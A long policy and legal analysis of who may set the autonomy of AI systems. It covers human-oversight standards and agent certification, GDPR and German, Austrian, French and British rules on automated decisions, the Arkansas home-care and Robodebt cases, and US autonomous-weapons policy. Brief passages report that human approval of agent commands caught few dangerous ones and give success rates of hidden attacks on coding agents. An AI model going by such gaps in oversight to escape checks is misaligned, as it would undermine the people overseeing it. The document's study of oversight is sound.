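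In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman stressed that harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. Her office closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case page for the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness.

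The standard's content could matter a great deal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, considers methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist might cover only whether the official has a button for rejecting the system's proposal. In an experiment, researchers would give officials some wrong refusals and count how many they caught. Anthropic's testers had such a button but almost always approved the command, so their arrangement would have passed the checklist even though it stopped only about one dangerous command in seven.

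### What the system can reach

An autonomy level doesn't specify what a system can do when it acts. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, by Safin and Balta, calls the latter agency and defines it as what the system can perceive and affect. They divide it into five levels of their own, which for the heating subsidy might look like this:

1. The system works only with text that the official gives it.
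2. It can also run safe internal checks, for example for missing dates on the form.
3. It can read the tax database but can't change anything.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as adding a draft refusal to the file.
5. It can take steps that are costly to undo, such as sending the refusal or making a payment.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as independent, and a designer can adjust either one alone. Safin and Balta reply that choosing them separately is unwise. The more autonomy a system has, the fewer chances people have to correct its mistakes, so it should have less power to cause lasting damage. A system that searches new legislation overnight and posts summaries for staff can safely run unsupervised. If it also changes official records, someone should approve those changes. Safin and Balta's curves for this trade-off are sketches, and an office has no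 experimental results from which to determine its own limit.

They also describe ways of moving a system along either scale. A checkpoint stops the work at a fixed step, however confident the system is. Escalation lets the system decide when to ask for help, which interrupts people less but depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty. An office can also withhold a tool, or have the system prepare changes for later release. With the last method, the system could work through every subsidy claim overnight but could not send any refusals.

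A statute that fixes only an AI system's autonomy level leaves the deployer to decide what the system can act on. Two systems at the approver level might pose very different risks if one drafts letters and the other can cancel 10,000 payments after a single careless click.

### Certificates and duties for suppliers

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level. The certifier, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate before working with the agent.

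The certificate would cover one technical specification and one operating environment. A new tool or a different environment could invalidate it, and the developer would have to apply again, perhaps through a faster procedure for small changes. This is sensible but demanding, because agents change often and a certifier would have many renewals to review. When Anthropic changed its default approval mode, for example, any certificate for the old product would have needed renewal.

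A certificate would help the benefits office know what it was buying. It couldn't show whether the office's official reads the files, and on its own it wouldn't bind anyone. Feng and colleagues concede that an approver-level agent may be about as risky as an observer-level one if a user will let it proceed with a simple click. A certifier would therefore have to study how people behave as well as how the agent behaves.

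Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, focus on what each party knows. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, while the deployer knows the use but may never learn of the weaknesses. Companies in between may adapt the model without knowing either very well. Yet most regulation holds the deployer responsible for the outcome.

They suggest copying British financial regulation, which requires firms that outsource services to make their suppliers agree to disclose developments that could affect their performance, cooperate with the regulator, and give access to data and premises. Under such a rule, a benefits office would have to buy from a developer that agreed to warn it before replacing the model. Britain can also regulate some suppliers directly. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party"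 if its failure could threaten the financial system.

They propose judging an AI system by whether it does at least as well as a human would in the same situation. They also want supervisors to watch systems while they run, probably with AI tools, because a report on last year's refusals comes too late to help the families affected. Both proposals would help a regulator detect when a system does its assigned task badly, but somebody still has to decide whether the state should hand over the task.

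### The case for leaving the choice to firms

Supporters of letting firms set autonomy can argue that firms know more about their systems than regulators do. Developers and deployers have the test results and logs, and engineers who understand them, while a regulator may struggle to hire such people. Critics can reply that no single firm knows enough. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably connect its customers' individual requests into complete agent sessions, so even the developer sees only part of what an agent does. But regulators usually know even less, and Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators can learn enough to prescribe safeguards for each use. Firms therefore have a good claim to design the safeguards, provided that the law makes them share what they know.

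Firms can also change safeguards faster than legislators can, which is a reason to let them set autonomy. A statute passed in 2025 might well have required a person to click approval before every consequential action, which would have locked in a method that Anthropic's testers showed to be weak. The company replaced that method within months of testing an alternative. But a firm can remove a good safeguard just as quickly, and nobody outside it is entitled to a say. A law can reduce that risk by specifying the result that oversight must achieve and leaving the method open.

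Finally, a firm that must pay for mistakes has a reason to avoid them. Reed and colleagues report that data protection authorities have refused to accept a system's autonomy as an excuse. When the Dutch tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate against benefit applicants, the regulator held it responsible for deploying the system and using its output. In practice, the argument from liability is the weakest of the three. Liability often falls on a deployer that can't inspect the model, and regulators tend to be more lenient with firms that followed official guidance. Close monitoring also creates evidence that others can use against the firm, so a badly designed liability rule may give it a reason not to monitor.

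### The case against

The people who choose the autonomy level often don't suffer when it is wrong. A programmer who gives an agent too much autonomy over her own code loses some of her own time, but when a benefits office gives one too much autonomy over heating subsidy claims, families go without heat. Firms can answer that they lose customers and reputation if their systems hurt people, and that pressure works tolerably well where people can leave. But a family can't take its claim to another benefits office, and the developer's customer is the office, which may be pleased with the savings.

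Competition may also push autonomy upwards. Anthropic advertises that business users of its automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes, although more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, also has an automatic review mode, as well as a full-access mode with fewer restrictions. The best counterargument is that buyers also pay for safety. Anthropic published a comparison in which none of 720 hidden attacks succeeded against its models in automatic mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex's equivalent, and it clearly expected customers to care. ExxonMobil, as described earlier, deliberately gives some of its systems less autonomy than they could handle. Competition does protect buyers from errors that would harm them, but it protects other people much less.

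Critics also object that nobody elected the software company. This objection is much stronger when the system exercises state power. If an office accepts a supplier's default without considering it, a product manager has in effect decided how officials treat claimants, who can't vote her out. Applied to software in general, the objection is too broad, since nobody elected the designers of the office's spreadsheets either. A free society lets firms make most decisions about their own products and work, and Parliament can intervene when it chooses.

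Firms are well placed to choose how to oversee an AI system, and a deployer should always be free to give a system less autonomy than the law allows. Firms have a much weaker claim to decide that a system may refuse people something they need and can't get elsewhere.

### When constitutional law reaches private firms

American constitutional rights mostly bind government, so a developer's default autonomy setting doesn't normally raise a constitutional question. A public benefits office that lets software refuse claims still has constitutional duties, because the refusal remains an act of the state. A bank that lets the same software refuse loans has to obey consumer and discrimination law, but usually not the Constitution.

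The coal case mentioned earlier, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), shows how the position changes when a statute gives private firms power over others. Under the law, if producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, those hours bound every company in the industry code. Companies that stayed out of the code paid a heavy tax. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". It presumed that officials have no personal stake in such rules, whereas the large producers could use the power against their competitors.

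Private groups may still help write rules if a public body stays in charge. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a later scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. In 2025, the majority in *Consumers' Research* applied the same reasoning to the private company that helps run the telephone fund, because the company prepares the figures and the FCC decides what carriers pay.

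A law that let the largest AI developers vote on a maximum autonomy level for everybody's agents would probably fail under *Carter Coal*, because those developers could choose a level that suited their products and shut out smaller rivals. If they only proposed the level and a regulator could change it, the law would be much more likely to survive. A compulsory certificate from a private certifier would need similar supervision by a regulator, even if the certifier had no products of its own. A certificate that customers ask for in their contracts would not raise this problem.

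A regulator that oversees private rule-makers needs real power over their rules. In 2022 a US federal appeals court struck down a horse-racing law under which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reject a private authority's rules only if they conflicted with the statute. Congress responded by letting the FTC change the rules itself. The European Commission describes a role for itself in AI standards that is uncomfortably close to the one the court rejected, since it can decline to approve a standard but says it can't interfere with the technical content.

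That American precedent has no force in Europe, and a developer there may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way. The *Meroni* doctrine on delegating discretion is more relevant. The private committee has little discretion if the oversight standard only specifies how a stop button should work, but if it sets how long an official must have for each refusal, the committee is weighing staff costs against a family's chance of a correct decision. That looks like the kind of political choice the Court of Justice reserved for the legislature in the sea-patrol case.

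## Public administration: who may authorise decisions without a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects on them or affect them about as much. Refusing a heating subsidy is clearly such a decision. The right doesn't apply if the person has explicitly consented or if a contract with them makes the decision necessary. Neither exception helps a benefits office much, because it has no contract with the family, and a family short of money can't freely withhold consent. The office therefore has to rely on the remaining exception, for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

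Article 22 does not specify who must make that law. Under the GDPR's preamble, a legal basis need not be an act of parliament unless the member state's constitution requires one. A minister's regulation can therefore satisfy EU law but violate the national constitution.

The safeguards are also vague. Where a decision rests on consent or a contract, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. In the explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*) to its 2026 bill on automated decisions, the Austrian government concedes that it is doubtful how far these minimum rights apply to decisions authorised by national law.

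A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an official signs it. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits system might need authorisation if the official who signs its refusals has 96 seconds for each and nearly always follows the system's proposal.

### Germany excludes discretion

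Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is the room courts leave officials to judge how a vague term applies, as examiners do when they grade a paper.

Under section 35a, a German authority may issue a decision without a human only if a *Rechtsvorschrift* allows it. An internal guideline isn't enough, but German lawyers generally take the term to include ministerial regulations and municipal bylaws as well as statutes. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) is therefore too narrow in saying that the authority needs a statute.

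Parliament must act before a minister can authorise fully automated decisions by regulation. Section 35a doesn't empower any minister to make such a regulation, so the power must come from another statute and be precise enough to satisfy Article 80 of the Basic Law. The Road Traffic Act, for example, allows fully automated decisions on online car registration, and a ministry's regulation supplies the details. For a decision that severely affects fundamental rights, parliament would have to settle more of those details itself under the essential-matters doctrine, as the 2023 data-analysis judgment required for the police.

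Section 35a also doesn't apply to benefits under Germany's Social Code, which has its own rule. Section 31a of the Code's tenth book already permits full automation unless something about a case calls for an official to handle it. It doesn't expressly ban automating discretionary decisions. As under the general act, the office must still take account of relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automated process would miss.

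### Austria lets the administration choose the cases

Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG) is the default code for nearly all official proceedings, from building permits to social assistance. It has required a human official to approve every written decision. On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted to add section 18a, which drops that requirement for types of case the administration itself selects.

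An Austrian government bill, printed beside the existing law in the *Textgegenüberstellung*, lets the highest authority responsible for a subject issue a regulation authorising decisions without a human. That authority could be a federal minister, a state government or a municipal council. If it hasn't issued a regulation, the office that handles the cases can. According to the explanatory notes, the office may also automate types of case that the minister's regulation leaves out, so omitting asylum claims from the regulation doesn't forbid their automation. The digital rights organisation epicenter.works points out that Austria's roughly 2,092 municipalities could each decide for their own local affairs. Parliament can still exclude a field, or authorise automation in it directly, through a specific statute.

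The type of case must be "suitable" for automation, considering the facts, the legal questions and the state of technology. Decisions that involve discretion can in principle be automated. The Austrian government reasons that an authority can sometimes set out in advance, in a regulation or decree, how it will use its discretion, and then program the system to follow that.

Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, told a parliamentary committee that the government had in mind only mass procedures, such as similar subsidy applications, and not individual building permits (APA-OTS, *KI in der Verwaltung*, 2026, a report from parliament's press service). The Austrian Economic Chamber, WKÖ (2026), supports the bill for simple, standardised mass procedures. But the bill's text doesn't limit section 18a to such procedures. It also doesn't exclude sensitive fields such as asylum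 or social assistance, an omission that epicenter.works objects to.

Anyone who gets an automated decision must be told in the letter that no human made it. They have two weeks to object and needn't give a reason. An objection cancels the decision at once, even if the decision was correct, and a human must decide the case again. The government doubts that protection could be much stronger if automation is still to save any work.

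The remedy is crude, though, because it cancels the whole decision. A family that receives €200 but thinks it was owed €300 can't contest only the missing €100. If it objects, it has no decision until an official makes a new one, which could be less generous.

The authority may also cancel or change an automated decision without proving any error, from the end of the objection period until two months after issue. The notes compare this power to an emergency brake for faults that may have affected many cases, and the authority must preserve existing rights as far as possible. For the family, this means a grant isn't secure for two months and is easier to take back than one from a human official.

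The notes describe a further safeguard, a plain-language summary with every automated decision, but the bill's wording of section 18a does not require one.

### The test of "decisive influence"

Under section 18a, the authority must have decisive influence (*bestimmender Einfluss*) on the automated process. The phrase comes from Austria's Constitutional Court, which ruled on computer-made decisions in the 1980s. In 1980 it held that a computer's output can express the authority's will if a responsible official approves the printout, or if the authority approves the program beforehand and leaves the staff who run it no choices.

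In 1987 the court accepted decisions that carried no official's name or signature. It held that a decision doesn't have to originate in a particular person's mind, as long as the authority named on it caused it and could decisively influence the process. The Australian majority in *Pintarich* took nearly the opposite view, that a decision requires a mental process. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court added in 2006 that the authority may hire a contractor to control the program.

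A fixed income table passes this test easily. A classifier or a language model may not, because its results are often hard to trace or predict. The government accepts this and sets four minimum conditions:

- the authority must be able to trace the system's workings sufficiently;
- a competent authority must test the system before use and document the tests;
- the authority must be able to intervene in the process;
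- it must keep checking that the decisions are lawful.

According to the notes, a system also normally mustn't keep changing how it reaches results while in use. An update for a new law or court ruling needs new approval and another test phase. But Cornelißen observes that the restriction on self-learning systems is only in the notes, so a court could give it less weight than the text of the Act.

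The government's argument about traceability is partly circular. The government asks for enough information to make a well-founded forecast of the results, given the current state of research on explaining such models, and says a stricter requirement would rule out machine learning in practice. That may be a reason to want an easier test, but it doesn't show that an authority that passes the test has decisive influence. According to epicenter.works, the four conditions are standard management of public IT projects and leave the question unanswered.

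That criticism is a little too harsh. An office that has tested a model on 10,000 old files knows roughly how often the model refuses deserving families, and the official who approves it accepts that rate. That is an important decision, even though it doesn't settle any one family's case. It is uncertain whether it satisfies the rulings of the 1980s, because the court was dealing with programs whose results an official could work out by hand.

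The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, criticised the draft for attributing automated decisions only to "the authority" and asked for a human to bear final responsibility. A named official would be easier to question and might take the test phase more seriously if she had to defend the result.

The law treats a lack of authority as a much more serious defect than a lack of testing, although an untested system may do the family more harm. An automated refusal has no legal effect if no regulation or statute covers the type of case. If the office skipped the test phase, the refusal is unlawful but becomes binding unless the family objects in time.

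The government counts a decision as human if an official comprehensively reviews the system's draft and then confirms it, and as fully automated if nobody reviews and confirms it. An official who signs without reading fits neither category. If she signs a refusal this way, the claimant could argue that the office has automated its refusals without the regulation it needs.

### The legality principle and the coalition's reply

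Article 18 of the Austrian constitution allows the administration to act only on the basis of statutes. The Constitutional Court infers from this that parliament must define a power precisely enough for judges to check how officials use it. A statute that merely hands a subject to the executive isn't enough. As under the German doctrine, the court demands more detail where a law interferes more seriously with people's rights.

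Opposition members raised such objections in the National Council, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). Markus Tschank of the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ) called the bill constitutionally questionable and complained that it authorised AI decisions in advance without clear limits. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens objected that the responsible authority, rather than parliament, decides where to automate.

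In committee, Michael Schilchegger of the FPÖ said he could imagine a unanimous vote if the statute itself listed the suitable fields and excluded complex procedures. epicenter.works also accepts full automation for clearly defined, low-risk mass procedures that follow fixed rules. It wants parliament to decide on the sensitive fields because the authority that writes the regulation may also benefit from automating its work.

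Selma Yildirim of the Social Democrats, one of the three governing parties, replied that the changes are constitutional. Her party argued in committee that the law only creates a framework. The government relies on the 1987 ruling, which found nothing unconstitutional in a decision that no official had signed. It also considers that the four conditions meet the constitutional requirements.

Supporters could add that a regulation under section 18a determines how an office decides, while a separate statute still determines what a family should get. This argument works well for an income table but less well for a hardship clause, where whoever writes the program's criteria helps determine who gets paid. "Suitable" means more than "appropriate" did in the invented American law, because the Act ties it to the facts, the legal questions and the technology, but it still leaves open whether a machine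 may refuse social assistance.

The timing of the risk assessment supports the opposition. Under the Austrian government's official impact assessment, the *Vorblatt und WFA*, nobody has to assess the data protection risks until someone chooses the types of case, because the risks depend on the data involved. That makes sense for a framework law, but members of parliament therefore voted without a risk assessment for any particular use.

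The constitutional objection is therefore plausible, though it may not invalidate the whole section. A regulation on social assistance would be easier to challenge than one on parking fees. A third of the National Council's members can bring a statute before the Constitutional Court, and the FPÖ and the Greens together hold more than a third of the seats.

The Federal Council, the upper house, approved the law on 8 October 2026 (APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026)). It takes effect at the end of the day the government publishes it in the law gazette. Even then, an office can't use section 18a until a regulation or special statute covers the type of case and the office has announced the automation on its website. The power applies only to proceedings that begin after that announcement.

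### One subsidy claim under German and Austrian rules

Suppose the subsidy has an income limit of €30,000 a year, and the hardship clause lets an office pay households with incomes up to €33,000. The family normally earns €28,500, but its €3,000 redundancy payment raised its income to €31,500. Assume also that the office grants or refuses the subsidy by a formal decision that people can challenge.

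Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, no system may refuse this family on its own, because an official has discretion over the hardship clause. If a legal provision allows automation, a system could pay a household with €25,000 and refuse one with €40,000, since the office has no choice in either case. An official must decide every case between €30,000 and €33,000. On the usual reading of section 35a, the office can't avoid this by programming its past hardship decisions into the system, because the law would still give the office a choice.

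If parliament had placed the subsidy in the Social Code, the family's lawyer would have to argue instead that a one-off payment is a circumstance that calls for an official. If the family had explained the payment on its form, the office would also have to consider that explanation, so a system that ignored the comments box would produce unlawful refusals.

In Austria, the minister could name heating subsidies in a regulation and issue a decree on hardship. The decree might disregard redundancy pay if the claimant is still out of work three months later. If the claimant found a job after ten weeks, the system would refuse the claim. The authority could easily show decisive influence, because the decree dictated the result. If the authority instead asked a language model to judge hardship freely, the government's argument about fixing discretion in advance wouldn't apply, and the authority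 would struggle to show that the case was suitable.

The Austrian family could object to the refusal briefly in writing, and an official would then have to decide. If the family didn't object within two weeks, the refusal would become binding, although the authority could still change it later in their favour.

Under its general act, German law requires an official to be involved before every hardship refusal, while Austrian law provides one afterwards for people who object. If an Austrian system wrongly refused 1,000 families and 300 of them objected, the other 700 would probably go without the money. A German official would see all 1,000 files, but she might approve many refusals without checking them properly if she had too little time. Austria's approach could be better for people who know their rights, because the official reconsiders the case from the start and isn't handed a proposed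 refusal to sign. It is worse for people who don't understand the refusal letter or are afraid to challenge the state.

### France and Britain

French law gives public bodies general permission to automate decisions but limits the systems they may use. A 2018 statute allowed them to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, without first getting a regulation for each type of case. Senators objected that self-learning software would make rules in place of the executive. The Constitutional Council upheld the statute on 12 June 2018 because the algorithm was to apply only rules and criteria that the responsible body had set beforehand.

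The Council therefore held that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The authority must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. If the person appeals to the authority, a human must be involved in answering.

A model that stops learning before the office installs it wouldn't revise its own rules. Using it could still be unlawful if the office could explain only how the model works in general, and not why a particular family got nothing. French authorities are therefore freer than Austrian ones to start automating, but probably less free to use a language model to do it.

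Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reverses the GDPR's default by generally allowing organisations to take significant decisions by automated means alone. Stricter conditions apply if the decisions use specially protected data, such as health records. Organisations must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Data protection law therefore no longer requires anyone to authorise most kinds of automated decision in advance.

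However, the Act doesn't give a benefits office a power that the office's own statute withholds. The office would still have to show that the Secretary of State may leave the decision to software, which *Carltona* may not allow. A manager who read only the data protection rules could easily miss this.

| Rule | Who can authorise full automation | Decisions with discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, general act | Parliament, or a body that a specific statute empowers to make rules | Excluded |
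| Germany, Social Code | Parliament has already authorised it, unless the case calls for an official | No express exclusion |
| Austria, section 18a | The highest competent authority or, failing that, the office itself, by regulation | Possible if the case is suitable |
| France | Parliament has given public bodies a general permission | Possible if the body sets the criteria and can explain the result |
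| Britain | Data protection law requires no prior authorisation in most cases, but the office needs a power to decide by machine | Data protection law has no special rule, but fettering is unlawful |

### Home care in Arkansas

Through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses used their own judgement to set each person's hours until 2016, when the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm. A nurse still visited and entered the answers to a long questionnaire, but the software set the hours, and she could not change them.

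Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours of help a week. The software gave her 32, although her condition had not improved. The lawsuits that followed revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. Officials struggled to explain the calculations, so people who lost care had little idea what to challenge.

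State law already required the department to consult the public before adopting such a rule. The department's published notice didn't make clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court left in place a temporary order against the system. In May 2018 a trial judge permanently barred the department from using the system because the department had not adopted it properly. The department later introduced a different assessment.

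A statute that named the algorithm and removed the nurses' discretion would have made the change public before people lost their carers. Disabled people and their families could then have fought it in the legislature. It might still have passed, because legislators like consistent treatment and lower costs. A statute would not have fixed the coding errors, but the department would probably have found the mistake over cerebral palsy if it had run the software on old files and asked nurses to review the largest cuts.

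### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used very simple software. From 2015 the government compared the annual income people had reported to the tax office with what they had told the benefits agency. Where the figures didn't match and people couldn't supply evidence of their earnings, the system averaged their annual income over the year's fortnights and billed them for any benefits they seemed not to have been entitled to.

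Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then lost his job and received benefits for the other 13. His earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The calculation therefore shows A$1,000 of income in every fortnight he was on benefits, when he earned nothing. It produces a debt even if he reported every payment honestly.

Under Australian law, entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so an average couldn't prove a debt. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014. The royal commission into the scheme found in 2023 that the proposal to cabinet nevertheless stated that no new legislation was needed. At its height the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as officials had previously handled in a year.

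According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment on a class action settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected some A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to return the money, and in the settlement it agreed to pay a further A$112 million. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

A statute that merely authorised automation wouldn't have stopped Robodebt, because Australian social security law already let computers make decisions. The government lacked legal authority for the income averaging. The scheme might even have seemed suitable under Austria's section 18a, since it was a mass procedure that used simple arithmetic. Officials also had decisive influence, because they had chosen the formula and could predict every result. Germany's rule against automating discretionary decisions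 wouldn't have helped either, because nobody was exercising discretion.

If the government had asked parliament for a law that allowed averaging, members could have seen how badly it works for people with irregular work, and the debate might have stopped the scheme. A determined majority might also have passed the law, which would have made the debts lawful but no more accurate.

Austria's right to object would have helped some people, since a short letter would have cancelled the demand. But a human official who used the same averages would have reached the same wrong result. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided several cases against the government because averaging didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal's decisions at that level weren't public, so other people who received demands didn't learn of them. The government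 abandoned debts based only on averages in November 2019, shortly before conceding a test case in the Federal Court.

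## Defence: who sets the autonomy of weapons

In the United States, the Department of Defense decides how far a weapon may act without a human. It does this through an internal order, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, and no statute sets the limit. The deputy secretary approved the current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), without a vote in Congress, and a successor could change it the same way.

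Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It still counts as autonomous if an operator watches and can stop it, which is roughly the observer level on the five-level scale. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general.

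Suppose the army wants a drone that circles a ten-kilometre square for two hours and attacks tanks. If an operator picks out one column and sends the drone after it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the drone searches the square and attacks every tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, even though the hardware may be the same. If its software marks a tank on the operator's screen and she approves the attack, it is semi-autonomous, even if she looked only briefly.

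### Two reviews and four exemptions

The drone that searches for tanks on its own needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the army can field it. The first reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check that the drone will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. They also check the legal review and the testing, which must allow for an enemy who tries to fool the system. If the army later substantially changes the algorithms or the intended targets, the drone needs both approvals again.

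Four kinds of weapon can skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, if they fire only at objects and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

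The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and explain why it was granted, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI legislation.

The public learns much less. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell how many weapons the three officials have examined or whether they have ever refused one.

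### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive's main standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Under this wording, the human judgment for the tank-hunting drone could be a commander's decision to launch it over a square where she expects only enemy vehicles, or an operator's confirmation of every tank. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy at the time, told reporters that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

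There is a respectable case for leaving the standard open. A gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs different supervision from a drone over a town, and it would be useless if a person had to approve each target. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted open wording in the Kalkar reactor case for a similar reason. But the reactor statute at least gave officials a direction, which the word "appropriate" does not. A defence secretary could therefore decide that much less human judgment is now appropriate without changing the directive's wording.

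The directive's rules on testing, time limits and operator training make the standard more specific, but one department writes the rule, interprets it and can waive it. Civilians in a war zone have no realistic way to challenge the department's interpretation, whereas the family refused a heating subsidy can at least go to court.

Much military AI also falls outside the senior review. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, analyses intelligence and proposes targets, which people then approve. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that American forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could process before Maven. That averages about one every 86 seconds, though many teams worked in parallel, so each target may have had far longer. As with the benefits official who has 300 refusals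 a day, it is doubtful whether people can check each decision properly at this pace. In September 2026 critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

Because a person selects the target, software that proposes targets is at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such software should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would be sensible, because the department would currently give its highest level of review to a drone that finds one tank by itself, but not to software that proposes a thousand buildings as targets.

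### The Senate committee's text

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to issue a new version of the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) asks for faster adoption of AI and respect for the chain of command.

Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, the yearly act that authorises military spending and sets policy. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would write the human-judgment standard and the senior review into statute. A secretary could then no longer abolish either by signing a new directive. The draft would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate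 human responsibility" over the use of force.

The committee says that responsibility requires operators to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if it fails. They must receive enough information to do so, and the system must keep records of its target data and the logic behind its selections. The department would also have to collect data on failures and near misses in one place. The system's records could be especially useful, because an investigator could see whether the operator had changed anything or had only clicked. The Pentagon has asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do the testing.

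Some of this language comes from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. His provision would stop the department from dropping the human-judgment standard, but the department would still decide how much judgment is appropriate. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, therefore overstate its effect when they write that it would in effect override Trump's rewrite of the directive by keeping humans involved in decisions to kill. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which also leaves "appropriate" undefined.

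Kelly's original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), has other loopholes. Its design duties apply only to the "maximum extent practicable", and its requirement that operators be able to supervise or stop a weapon applies only "when appropriate given system design". If the final law keeps those words, a manufacturer could build a drone with no radio link and argue that a stop command is inappropriate for that design.

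The committee's much firmer rule on nuclear weapons prohibits the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The legislature would set the autonomy level for this one task itself and leave the executive nothing to interpret. But the ban doesn't cover AI that chooses nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also wanted to ban, and a president could still ask a model for advice on whether to launch.

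For ordinary weapons, too, Congress had more precise options, such as Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal that AI systems involved in the use of force must make no more errors than trained human operators. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven recognised tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. The software has presumably improved since, but a requirement like Slotkin's would oblige the department to show it. Just Security also notes that none of the Senate bills specifies how much time and information an operator needs for her approval to be meaningful.

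### The House bill of July 2026

In July, Republican Tom Barrett and Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs announced a separate bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. It covers any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". The bill doesn't define the second term, but it would naturally include Maven, so the bill covers more than the directive's senior review does.

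The bill would require the department to name who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Decisions to use such systems for intentionally lethal purposes would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Beyer said that no machine should ever have the power to decide by itself to kill a human being, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill's text is weaker than that, because the word "or" makes oversight alone enough. The tank-hunting drone could attack by itself while an operator watched. The decision "to use such a system" might also mean only the decision to launch it.

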